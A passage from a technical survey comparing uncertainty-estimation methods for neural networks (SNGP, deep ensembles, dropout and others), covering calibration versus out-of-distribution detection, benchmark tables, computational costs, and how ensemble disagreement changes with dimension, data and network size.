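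A ranking of complete methods doesn't show how much spectral normalisation contributed. Regression on tabular data may also be a poor guide to images, where distances between inputs correspond less well to meaning. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) found that SNGP gave OOD images higher entropy than an ordinary ResNet-18 or dropout did. SNGP changes both the hidden layers and the output layer, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

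A single network has only one set of features, however well spaced they are. Gillis and Trappenberg count SNGP among the strongest single-network methods but point out that it doesn't capture the uncertainty between modes, meaning the differences between networks that training leads to separate basins. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend an ensemble of SNGP networks where resources permit. On user requests, their ten-network ensemble had an AUC of 0.973, which was 0.004 above that of a single SNGP, a difference well within the margin of error.

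## Does better detection cost calibration?

A method can improve either OOD detection or calibration and leave the other unchanged or make it worse, so a higher detection AUC doesn't show that a network's probabilities are more reliable. Detection only requires OOD inputs to get higher uncertainty scores than ID inputs, while calibration requires confidence on ID inputs to match the share of correct answers.

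A badly chosen setting in SNGP can harm calibration without changing how a detector ranks inputs. Suppose a two-class SNGP gives a familiar input a mean score of 4 with a variance of 0.1, and an unfamiliar input a mean score of 2 with a variance of 1. SNGP's correction formula turns these into probabilities of 0.98 and 0.84. If the setting makes both variances 100 times too large, the probabilities become 0.86 and 0.58. The familiar input still has the lower variance and the higher confidence, so a detector ranks the two inputs as before. But if the network is right on 98% of such familiar inputs, its confidence is now 12 percentage points too low.

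### What ECE reveals about epistemic uncertainty

Researchers differ on whether to use ECE when comparing epistemic methods. Roderick and colleagues relied on AUCs, entropies and interval widths, while Liu and colleagues reported ECE for every method they tested.

ECE is open to criticism because it depends only on the top probability for labelled inputs, and that probability mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also reject ECE as a training objective, because a model that ignores its input can reach an ECE of zero. They prefer proper scoring rules such as the log loss, which penalise such a model.

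Still, ECE is not irrelevant to epistemic uncertainty, because ignoring that uncertainty can make a network overconfident even on familiar inputs. Take a two-class problem with two ensemble members. Each gives 0.9 to its preferred class and is right on 80% of inputs, so either member alone has an ECE of 0.10. Suppose they agree on 80% of the inputs. On the other 20% their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is right half the time. To reach 80% overall, they must be right on 87.5% of the inputs where they agree. The ensemble's ECE is then

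$$0.8 \times |0.9 - 0.875| + 0.2 \times |0.5 - 0.5| = 0.02$$

Disagreement between the members has removed most of the overconfidence. But we could also divide one member's scores by a constant, which would lower its confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 on every input and bring its ECE to zero. Its ECE would then be lower than the ensemble's, even though its uniform confidence couldn't be used to identify doubtful inputs. ECE can therefore reveal that the total uncertainty is wrong, but it can't confirm that the epistemic part is right.

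ECE does respond to detection if the test includes OOD inputs and counts every prediction on them as wrong. Suppose a network gives 80 familiar inputs a confidence of 0.9 and gets 72 of them (90%) right. If it also gives 20 unfamiliar inputs 0.9, only 72 of the 100 predictions are right and the ECE is 0.18. If it gives the unfamiliar inputs 0.1 instead, the ECE is 0.02.

Better detection can come with worse calibration, but it doesn't have to. In their test on users' requests, Liu and colleagues measured calibration on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. Adding the Gaussian-process layer to the plain language model improved detection but raised the ECE from 0.024 to 0.075. Adding spectral normalisation instead also improved detection, but raised the ECE to 0.037. SNGP, which combines the two changes, improved detection further and reduced the ECE to 0.014.

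### Results on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues published the fullest comparison of SNGP and ensembles on both measures in 2022. They trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 ten times with each method and averaged the results. Each ensemble had ten networks, and dropout used ten passes per image. The detection score was always the top softmax probability.

The comparison included two more single-network methods. IsoMax+ trains a network to place each image's features close to a learned prototype of its class, and computes the class probabilities from the distances to the prototypes. DUQ-GP combines a Gaussian-process layer with a gradient penalty, which directly limits how sharply the features respond to changes in the input. The "corrupted" column gives the ECE on test images with 15 kinds of noise, blur and similar damage.

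| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted | AUC, SVHN | AUC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| IsoMax+ | 95.6% | 0.525 | 0.439 | 0.959 | 0.918 |
| DUQ-GP | 95.8% | 0.027 | 0.149 | 0.939 | 0.900 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.8% | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
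| SNGP | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Dropout | 95.7% | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.4% | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| SNGP ensemble | 96.4% | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.967 | 0.920 |

The Gaussian-process layer improved both calibration and detection without reducing accuracy. Dropout improved calibration even more, but it had the lowest AUC against SVHN, below that of the plain network.

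IsoMax+ is the clearest case of a good ranking with badly scaled probabilities. It detected SVHN images about as well as SNGP and had the highest AUC of any single network against CIFAR-100, but its ECE was 0.525. Liu and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence. If the network is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy (95.6%) minus its ECE, or about 0.43. On corrupted images the ECE fell to 0.439, but only because accuracy dropped by 16.5 points while average confidence dropped by about 8 points.

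The fault is probably easy to correct. Liu and colleagues report a log loss of 0.214 for IsoMax+, but an average confidence of 0.43 implies a log loss of at least $-\ln 0.43 = 0.84$, so the two figures cannot come from the same probabilities. They presumably computed the log loss from scores on a larger scale, in which case multiplying the scores by a constant would remove much of the ECE.

### Results on CIFAR-100

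CIFAR-100 is harder, and the plain network is much more overconfident on it.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted | AUC, SVHN | AUC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| IsoMax+ | 77.3% | 0.663 | 0.455 | 0.770 | 0.786 |
| DUQ-GP | 79.7% | 0.112 | 0.269 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 80.5% | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
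| Gaussian-process layer only | 80.3% | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Dropout | 80.2% | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.5% | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| SNGP ensemble | 82.5% | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

IsoMax+ ranked well on CIFAR-10 but is the worst method here on both calibration and detection. Dropout again affected calibration much more than detection. It cut the plain network's ECE by more than two thirds but left the AUC against SVHN almost unchanged.

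Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between low ECE and high AUC against SVHN is 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100. Both correlations are positive, so there is no sign of a trade-off between calibration and detection. The higher one is weak evidence of a general link, though, because several methods share a Gaussian-process layer and aren't independent cases.

Neither SNGP nor the deep ensemble was the better detector in every comparison. A single SNGP had the higher AUC against SVHN on both tasks (0.960 against 0.947, and 0.846 against 0.812). The ensemble had the higher AUC when the OOD images came from the other CIFAR set (0.914 against 0.902, and 0.814 against 0.798). The second result fits Liu and colleagues' argument that ensembles mainly add uncertainty near the decision boundary, since near-OOD images probably often fall there. The ensemble was slightly better calibrated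 on CIFAR-10, while SNGP was better calibrated on CIFAR-100, by a wide margin on corrupted images.

Spectral normalisation contributed little to these results. Liu and colleagues compared the Gaussian-process layer with and without it in four settings: alone, with dropout, in an ensemble, and with AugMix, which trains on blends of distorted copies of each image. In all four, adding spectral normalisation lowered the AUC against SVHN by 0.002 to 0.007 on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.010 to 0.015 on CIFAR-100. Most of these differences are within the margins of error. The ECE never changed by more than 0.004.

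Changing the training images with AugMix had a larger effect. The plain CIFAR-10 network then had an ECE of 0.014 and AUCs of 0.958 and 0.923, which were about as good as or better than SNGP's results without AugMix. Its ECE on corrupted images fell from 0.153 to 0.035, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these images resemble the distorted ones in training. The Gaussian-process layer still helped on CIFAR-100, where AugMix alone gave an ECE of 0.082 and an AUC of 0.814 against SVHN, while SNGP with AugMix gave 0.042 and 0.870.

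### One set of probabilities, several AUCs

A classifier has one ECE, because it gives one set of probabilities, but it has a different AUC for each uncertainty score that researchers compute from it. Liu and colleagues tried four scores on the same CIFAR-100 networks, with these AUCs against SVHN:

| Score | Plain network | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.799 | 0.846 |
| Dempster–Shafer score | 0.841 | 0.894 |
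| Mahalanobis distance | 0.764 | 0.533 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.755 | 0.712 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class mean, allowing for the spread of the features. The relative version subtracts the distance to the mean of the whole training set. Liu and colleagues suspect that networks with a Gaussian-process layer keep background details in their features, which interfere with the Mahalanobis distance.

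SNGP's ECE is 0.030 in every row, but its AUC ranges from near chance to 0.894. The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of network. Switching the plain network to the Dempster–Shafer score brought its AUC to 0.841, close to the 0.846 that SNGP reached with the top probability. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, however, the same switch lowered SNGP's AUC from 0.798 to 0.784.

### When averaging makes calibration worse

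Ensembling usually raises accuracy, and it lowers confidence whenever the members disagree about the top class. The top probability of an average can't exceed the average of the members' top probabilities:

$$\max_k \bar p_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_{m,k}$$

Both effects help when the members are overconfident. On ImageNet, an ensemble of plain networks reduced the ECE from 0.032 to 0.017. But if the members are already well calibrated, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident. A single SNGP had an ECE of 0.013 on ImageNet, and an ensemble of SNGPs had an ECE of 0.039. The ensemble also raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.1%. If the single network's average confidence matched its accuracy, that increase alone would open a gap of 0.020 between confidence and accuracy.

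In the bacteria test, ensembling also raised both SNGP's AUC, from 0.672 to 0.687, and its ECE, from 0.019 to 0.049. On CIFAR-100, using dropout with SNGP raised the ECE from 0.030 to 0.128 and slightly lowered the AUC against SVHN, from 0.846 to 0.840.

Adjusting the scale of the scores after averaging might prevent this. SNGP's setting for this is $\sigma$, the scale of its prior variance. Liu and colleagues list separate values of $\sigma$ for the ensembles on both CIFAR datasets, where ensembling did not raise the ECE, but only one value each for ImageNet and bacteria. Separate values can't be the whole explanation, because the user-request test also had a single value and its ECE fell from 0.014 to 0.009.

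### SNGP's low ECE and its wide intervals

In the 2023 comparison by Roderick and colleagues, SNGP's intervals on familiar superconductors were 5.6 times as wide as those of the ensembles. This doesn't contradict SNGP's low ECE on CIFAR, because ECE compares confidence with accuracy, while the width of an interval depends only on how far the posterior samples spread. Intervals are too wide only if they cover the true value more often than they should. By the rough estimate given earlier, SNGP's intervals had about the right coverage and the ensembles' were much too narrow, so SNGP's were better calibrated.

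The MNIST result from the same comparison is harder to reconcile with a low ECE. SNGP classified 98.5% of digits correctly with an average confidence of at most about 0.12, so its ECE must have been at least 0.86. Liu and colleagues measured 0.017 for the same method on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset.

Tuning could account for much of this difference. Liu and colleagues chose $\sigma$ by the log loss on held-out data, which penalises probabilities that are too flat. Roderick and colleagues chose their image models by criteria that do not necessarily penalise flat probabilities. Liu and colleagues say that SNGP's calibration is sensitive to $\sigma$, and compare its role to temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant fitted on held-out data. For single networks, their chosen values of $\sigma$ ranged from 0.001 for bacteria to 20 for CIFAR-10, so a value that suits one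 task may be wrong by orders of magnitude on another.

The two teams may also have turned scores into probabilities differently, one with the correction formula and the other by sampling. This is a less likely cause than the tuning, because both methods gave similar results when Liu and colleagues compared them.

SNGP's low ECE therefore depends on fitting $\sigma$ to labelled data from the task. The plain network in the CIFAR tables has no such setting, which weakens the comparison, and temperature scaling might have brought its ECE down to a similar level. Dividing the logits by a constant is less likely to explain SNGP's higher AUC, because it changes how inputs rank by top probability only when they differ in how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes.

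### Calibration under shift

A network's confidence often stays high when images deteriorate, so testing calibration only on familiar images is lenient. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested single-pass methods, including SNGP and DDU, on gradually worsening images. For classification they used corrupted photographs. For segmentation they used corrupted street scenes from Cityscapes and scenes from the driving simulator CARLA.

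They found that the methods detected OOD data well but many were poorly calibrated under shift, which they consider a serious obstacle to practical use. They also found that some ways of regularising the hidden layers were only weakly related to either detection or calibration. This agrees with the small effect of spectral normalisation in the CIFAR tables.

The finding does not necessarily contradict SNGP's ECE of 0.060 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which was less than half the deep ensemble's 0.146. Postels and colleagues define calibration as how well an uncertainty score tracks the model's performance, which is not what ECE measures. For example, suppose a network is right on 90% of lightly blurred images and 60% of heavily blurred ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each.

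| Model | Confidence, light blur | Confidence, heavy blur | ECE | Tracks performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | no |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | yes |

Model A has a perfect ECE, because it is right on 75% of all the images, but its confidence doesn't show which images are harder. Model B has a poor ECE, but its confidence falls as its accuracy does. A method could therefore do well on the test by Liu and colleagues and badly on the one by Postels and colleagues. The second definition also applies to scores that are not probabilities, such as DDU's feature density, for which ECE has no meaning.

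Given the conclusion about "many" methods, a low ECE on corrupted images is not enough to show that SNGP's uncertainty tracks its errors as the level of corruption changes. The conclusion does not, however, establish that SNGP itself fails.

### Two larger benchmarks

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, running each five times. The OOD images were mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs, which reduced accuracy by 27%. Their labels still apply, so the test measures detection of covariate shift, not new classes.

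The best detector of damaged photographs used the Mahalanobis distance, but it was useless for telling correct predictions from wrong ones on familiar images. The team had also fitted it using corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage in detection disappeared at the next level of severity.

DDU was the worst detector in the later benchmark, with an AUC of 0.675, although it had beaten a three-network ensemble on ImageNet-O in its developers' test. ImageNet-O contains classes absent from the training data, while the later benchmark contains damaged images of the training classes, so a method's rank on one kind of shift may not hold for another.

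Among the methods that produce several predictions per input, the best detector was a shallow ensemble, whose members share one network body but have separate output layers. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of reducing the predictions to one score and kept the best for each method. The best score often measured something other than disagreement among the predictions. With mutual information, which does measure disagreement, the shallow ensemble did no better than a plain network. The epistemic and aleatoric parts of the entropy split were also almost interchangeable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method that produces several predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that the data alone account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

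The methods differed much less at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones on familiar images. Most had an AUC within 0.014 of the plain network's. The exceptions were two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, which output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass and did considerably better. But they were less accurate, which cancelled this advantage when the networks could abstain on uncertain images.

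The 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, which also used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, found a similar contrast between the two tasks. On far-OOD images, several methods clearly beat a single network, including the deep ensemble and CreRL, which represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions. The two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, were among the worst. At rejecting familiar images that the network was likely to get wrong, a single network was hard to beat, and both evidential methods did worse than it.

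An ensemble can improve far-OOD detection considerably but do little for the ranking of ordinary mistakes. Both tasks depend only on the order of the scores, so neither tests whether predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

### What the methods cost

The table compares the costs of the methods on CIFAR-100, with ten members per ensemble. The storage figures are estimates based on a Wide ResNet 28-10, which has about 36.5 million weights, and on a Gaussian-process layer with 1,024 random features.

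| Method | Training | Extra numbers stored | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 run | none | 1 |
| SNGP | 1 run, about 25% longer | 1.7 million | 1 |
| Dropout | 1 run | none | 10 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 runs | 329 million | 10 |
| SNGP ensemble | 10 runs, each about 25% longer | 346 million | 10 |

SNGP takes longer to train because Liu and colleagues used 250 passes through the data instead of the 200 in the original Wide ResNet recipe. Spectral normalisation itself adds little training time, since one step of power iteration per update was enough. Postels and colleagues point out that the gradient penalty in DUQ-GP requires much more computation, because training must differentiate the gradients a second time.

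SNGP needs about 1.8 million extra multiplications for each new image, mostly to compute the random features and the variance. This adds well under 0.1% to the roughly five billion that the network itself needs. Measured time can grow by a larger percentage, but *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced SNGP, also describes the measured overhead as small.

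SNGP and ensembling improve different measures. Replacing the plain CIFAR-100 network with an SNGP reduced the ECE by 0.077 and raised the AUC against SVHN by 0.047, but it added only 0.003 to the AUC against CIFAR-10 and did not improve accuracy. Replacing one SNGP with ten raised accuracy by 2.2 points and the AUC against CIFAR-10 by 0.021, with no gain against SVHN. Moving from one SNGP to an ensemble therefore takes ten times the computation and mainly improves accuracy and near-OOD detection. Ten passes with dropout gave about the same ECE as a single pass through SNGP, but detection was barely better than with the plain network.

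## What happens as inputs, models and training costs grow?

Researchers say that an uncertainty method "scales" if it still works with more values in each input, more training examples, longer training, or a larger network. A method that handles one kind of growth may not handle another. SNGP's output layer, for example, can handle a million training images with little computation, whether or not the distances between the images are meaningful.

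### Distance in many dimensions

A distance-based detector needs familiar inputs to be closer to the training data than unfamiliar ones. To see how dimension affects this, take two random points whose $d$ coordinates are independent standard normal values. Their difference in each coordinate has a variance of 2, so their squared distance has a mean of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. The relative spread is

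$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

As $d$ grows, the spread shrinks towards zero, and nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart.

The table shows this effect on a simple detector that scores each input by its average squared distance to the training data. The OOD inputs differ from the ID inputs only in one feature, which is shifted by ten standard deviations. The input dimensions match those of a one-dimensional toy problem, the superconductor data, MNIST and CIFAR.

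| Dimensions | Relative spread of squared distance | AUC, one feature shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 81 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 784 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3,072 | 0.026 | 0.81 |

The shift is obvious in the affected feature alone, but the detector can miss it. The shift adds 100 to the squared distance, and ordinary variation in the other 3,071 features also moves that distance by about 80.

More dimensions can also make detection easier. If every feature shifts by one standard deviation, the AUC rises from 0.64 with one feature to 1.00 with 81, because the shift adds up faster than the random variation. Extra dimensions therefore hurt detection mainly when an unfamiliar input differs from familiar ones in only a few features.

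A Gaussian process on raw inputs has a related difficulty. With the kernel $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2}$, two typical points in 3,072 dimensions have a kernel value of about $e^{-3072}$, which is effectively zero. The kernel then treats every new input as far from all the training data, even one from the same distribution. Dividing all distances by $\sqrt{3072}$ avoids this, but about 95% of pairs then have a kernel value between 0.35 and 0.39. The process can still learn broad trends, but its kernel values barely separate the training examples relevant to a new input from the rest.

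Learned features help because training moves images of the same class together and images of different classes apart. If squared distances are about 1 within a class and 10 between classes, the kernel values are 0.61 and 0.007, which differ enough to distinguish the classes. However, learning the features can also cause feature collapse.

Real images are also less extreme than random points, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and the pixel values do not vary independently. If the inputs are normally distributed and $\lambda_i$ is their variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the relative spread is $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

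$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose 20 directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 3,052 share the rest. The effective dimension is then about 25, and the relative spread is 0.28 instead of 0.026. These proportions are illustrative, but they show why judging the problem by the number of pixels exaggerates it.

### Why output penalties need real images

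Input dimension also determines where an output-regularised ensemble or a GPN can get its unlabelled inputs. Roderick and colleagues sampled them uniformly between −2 and 2 in their one-dimensional problem. A hundred points are 0.04 apart on average, so they cover that interval well. The superconductor data has 81 dimensions, so a grid with ten points along each axis would need $10^{81}$ points.

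Uniform sampling in thousands of dimensions also almost never produces anything that looks like a photograph. If pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1, two neighbouring pixels differ by less than 0.1 with probability 0.19. A smooth patch of 8 by 8 pixels contains 32 separate pairs of neighbours, and the probability that every pair differs by less than 0.1 is about $10^{-23}$, even in a single colour channel. A penalty computed on such samples would train the members to disagree about noise, but not necessarily about house numbers, so the method needs real images.

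Roderick and colleagues also treat a prior network's outputs at different inputs as independent, arguing that the covariance between two sampled inputs is nearly always close to zero in high-dimensional problems. This is true of a kernel that decays quickly with distance. It is less certain for the random networks they used as priors, because the covariance of a random network's outputs depends largely on the angle between the inputs. Two images with only positive pixel values point in broadly similar directions unless the average image is subtracted first.

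### Tests that vary the dimension

The 2023 comparison covers problems with 1, 81, 784 and 3,072 inputs, but the task type, network depth and OOD data also changed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. The one-dimensional problem had six observations and no AUC. Roderick and colleagues instead compared the predictions on that problem with those of a slow simulation that samples from the true posterior.

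The Neural Testbed, an open-source test suite by Osband and colleagues, comes closer to a controlled test. It generates artificial classification problems from random neural networks, so researchers know the process that produced the labels. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) describes a two-dimensional version and claims that findings from it carry over to complex, high-dimensional decision problems. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) used problems with several input dimensions and several levels of label noise, with ten random seeds per setting by default.

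The suite scores predictions for single inputs and also joint predictions, which are probabilities for the labels of several inputs at once. Suppose the two members of an ensemble use different rules to predict ten labels. One gives probability 1 to all ten being "yes", and the other gives probability 1 to all ten being "no". For each single input, the ensemble gives "yes" a probability of ½, as a model of fair coin tosses would. But the ensemble's joint prediction also gives ten "yes" labels a probability of ½, while the coin-toss model gives them 1/1,024. If all ten labels are "yes", the log loss of the joint prediction is 0.69 for the ensemble and 6.93 for the coin-toss model. Joint predictions can therefore distinguish lack of knowledge from randomness when single predictions can't.

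*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) found that, after tuning, all the methods it compared made similarly good single predictions. Its own method, the epinet, made better joint predictions with less computation. An epinet is a small network attached to an ordinary one. It takes a random code as input, and different codes lead to different predictions. The epinet tested had two hidden layers of 15 units each.

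Even these tests are weak evidence about the effect of dimension alone. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* combines its results so that problems of different dimensions contribute roughly equally to the final score, which hides any trend. It also tunes weight decay over a range proportional to the number of inputs, so a problem with 100 inputs gets values ten times as large as one with 10. This is a reasonable way to treat each problem fairly, but it changes the training settings along with the dimension. The final score also measures the quality of joint predictions, not the AUC for OOD detection.

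A cleaner experiment would add irrelevant features to a problem in which two features determine the label, while keeping the number of examples, the network and the OOD shift fixed. The table of AUCs above shows the results of such an experiment for a simple distance score, but none of the comparisons described so far tests trained ensembles or SNGP this way.

### More training examples

With $N$ training examples, an exact Gaussian process stores $N^2$ kernel values and takes on the order of $N^3$ operations. SNGP's approximation with $D$ random features takes on the order of $ND^2$ operations to accumulate its matrix and $D^3$ to invert it. The figures in the table are for $D = 1{,}024$ and eight bytes per number, and they exclude the memory and computation used by the network itself.

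| Training examples | Memory, exact | Operations, exact | Operations, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 MB | $1.0 \times 10^{9}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 50,000 (CIFAR) | 20 GB | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet) | 13 TB | $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ |

The exact method takes fewer operations than the approximation for 1,000 training examples, but over 2,000 times as many for CIFAR. Doubling the training set multiplies the number of operations by eight for the exact method and by only two for the approximation. The approximation's matrix takes up about 8 MB regardless of the number of examples.

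The saving has a price. An exact Gaussian process returns to its full prior variance far from the data, no matter how many examples it has seen. The approximation has only 1,024 weights to be uncertain about, and enough data can pin them all down. In the worst case, the examples spread evenly over all 1,024 directions of the random features. If each example has a weight of 0.09 in the precision matrix, as it does when the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and the prior variance is 1, the variance at a distant point is about

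$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.09N/1024}$$

This value should be 1, but it is 0.19 for 50,000 examples and 0.009 for 1.28 million. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs would then have nearly the same variance, so variance would no longer identify the unfamiliar ones. The problem is less severe with real features, because they cluster by class and leave many directions almost unused. But a number of random features that is enough for CIFAR may be too few for a much larger dataset.

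### More training time

Roderick and colleagues measured how much training time GPN and the two regularised ensembles need to become good detectors on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. They trained ensemble members two at a time on the superconductor data and five at a time on CIFAR-10. After each group, they computed the AUC of the ensemble so far and plotted it against the total training time. On both tasks, GPN reached a high AUC in much less time than either ensemble.

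These curves measure computation, so they don't show how well any method works on larger inputs. They also favour GPN, because ensemble members could have trained in parallel on separate machines, and because only the output-regularised ensemble also had access to OOD data. The parameter-regularised ensemble had an AUC of only 0.49 on CIFAR-10 even with ten members, so a lack of training time doesn't explain its poor result there.

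Training time also excludes the computation needed for predictions. GPN used 100 samples per input and had about twice as many parameters as one ensemble member. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, each GPN prediction took about twenty times as much computation as one from a ten-member ensemble. A system that trains once and then makes millions of predictions might therefore use less computation with the ensemble.

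Training the same networks for longer instead reduces disagreement among the ensemble members, because weight decay keeps shrinking the unused weights that cause it. A weight that shrinks by 0.01% per step falls to 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to 0.7% after 50,000.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves more generally that if the training objective has a single solution that every ensemble member approaches, the expected disagreement between members tends to zero as training continues, whatever the ensemble's size. The epistemic uncertainty does not change, because it is a property of the problem and the data.

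If the objective has more than one solution, the ensemble's disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights. In a linear model, for example, training never changes the weights along directions that are absent from the data. If the weights start with standard deviation $\alpha$ and the correct prior has standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble's variance is therefore $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, it is 100 times too small. The factor is the same at every input, so this error doesn't affect the AUC.

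### Larger networks disagree less

Researchers have also seen disagreement shrink in larger networks. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers, varying the layer width and the number of training examples. They repeated the experiment with dropout, taking 30 samples per image. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data and rise with more parameters, since a larger model can fit the same data in more ways.

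On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few examples, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected it to be highest. They call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". There, SVHN images had lower mutual information on average than CIFAR-10 images, and the AUC was below 0.5. The AUC was also below 0.5 for small networks trained on many examples, which they could not explain. Large networks trained on many examples detected SVHN well.

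In a follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) counted how often mutual information rose with network size and fell with more training data, as it is expected to. They increased the hidden layers from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024, and the training data from 0.5% of the available examples to all of them. For deep ensembles, mutual information rose in 0% of the steps to a larger network on MNIST, 17% on SVHN and 15% on CIFAR-10. It fell in 100%, 88% and 42% of the steps to a larger training set on the same three datasets, respectively.

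Fellaji and colleagues prove that, under the exact posterior, new examples reduce mutual information on average. The violations of this pattern on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that the ensembles approximate the posterior poorly. The expectation that uncertainty grows with model size has weaker support. It holds in their linear regression example, where the variance is proportional to the number of features. But as a network with suitably scaled weights becomes wider, its posterior approaches that of a fixed Gaussian process, so the correct uncertainty should level off at a nonzero value.

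To restore the disagreement, Fellaji and colleagues proposed a "conflictual" loss, which gives each member a slight preference for its own class. This has the same effect as adding one false example of that class for every 20 real ones. With this loss, larger networks had higher mutual information in at least 96% of steps on every dataset. The table averages the results over all network and training-set sizes.

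| Training data (OOD data) | Mutual information, ordinary | Mutual information, conflictual | AUC, ordinary | AUC, conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.014 | 0.245 | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| SVHN (CIFAR-10) | 0.079 | 0.427 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 (SVHN) | 0.102 | 0.507 | 0.691 | 0.742 |

Mutual information on familiar images rose by a factor of 5 to 17, but the AUC rose clearly only on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly on MNIST.

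The conflictual loss also creates disagreement that more data cannot remove. For a training image of a 4, the ensemble member biased toward "7" minimizes its loss by assigning 95.2% probability to "4" and 4.8% to "7". If all ten members do the same with their own classes, their mutual information is about 0.10 nats, whereas epistemic uncertainty on such images should approach zero as the data grow.

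### Why disagreement might shrink

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch suggests that a large network already behaves like an ensemble because its wide layers average over many units. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its networks would differ less from one another because each is already an average.

The effect is easy to calculate when the groups are explicit. Suppose each network sees an unfamiliar shape and gives "4" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. We group the networks, average the predictions within each group and compute the mutual information between many groups.

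| Networks per group | Mutual information between groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 0.087 |
| 12 | 0.027 |

The overall prediction remains at even odds, so the predictive entropy stays at 0.693 nats. The disagreement is now inside the groups, where a score that compares only the groups' averages can't measure it.

Kirsch tested this with 24 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, regrouping them in stages from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on SVHN fell and the AUC slowly declined. He considers the decline large enough to cancel a leading method's advantage over a simple baseline. But there were also fewer groups, and estimates from fewer samples are noisier. For normally distributed predictions, the typical error of a variance estimate is 29% with 24 samples and 141% with two. This noise, rather than the averaging within groups,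 may explain some of the lost AUC.

He also repeated the MNIST experiment with ten-network ensembles of increasing width. Mutual information fell on both digits and clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gap between the mean scores on the two datasets narrowed even though the AUC improved slightly, so the gap alone would be a misleading measure of detection.

Kirsch looked for a hidden ensemble inside a single wide network by training ten masks, each keeping some of the network's weights and switching off the rest. He required each masked network to classify the training digits well and encouraged the masks to differ. The ten masked networks recovered most of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble, but their predictive entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's softmax entropy. Training the masks to differ may have created some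 of the networks' disagreement, so the result fits his hypothesis without proving it, as he acknowledges.

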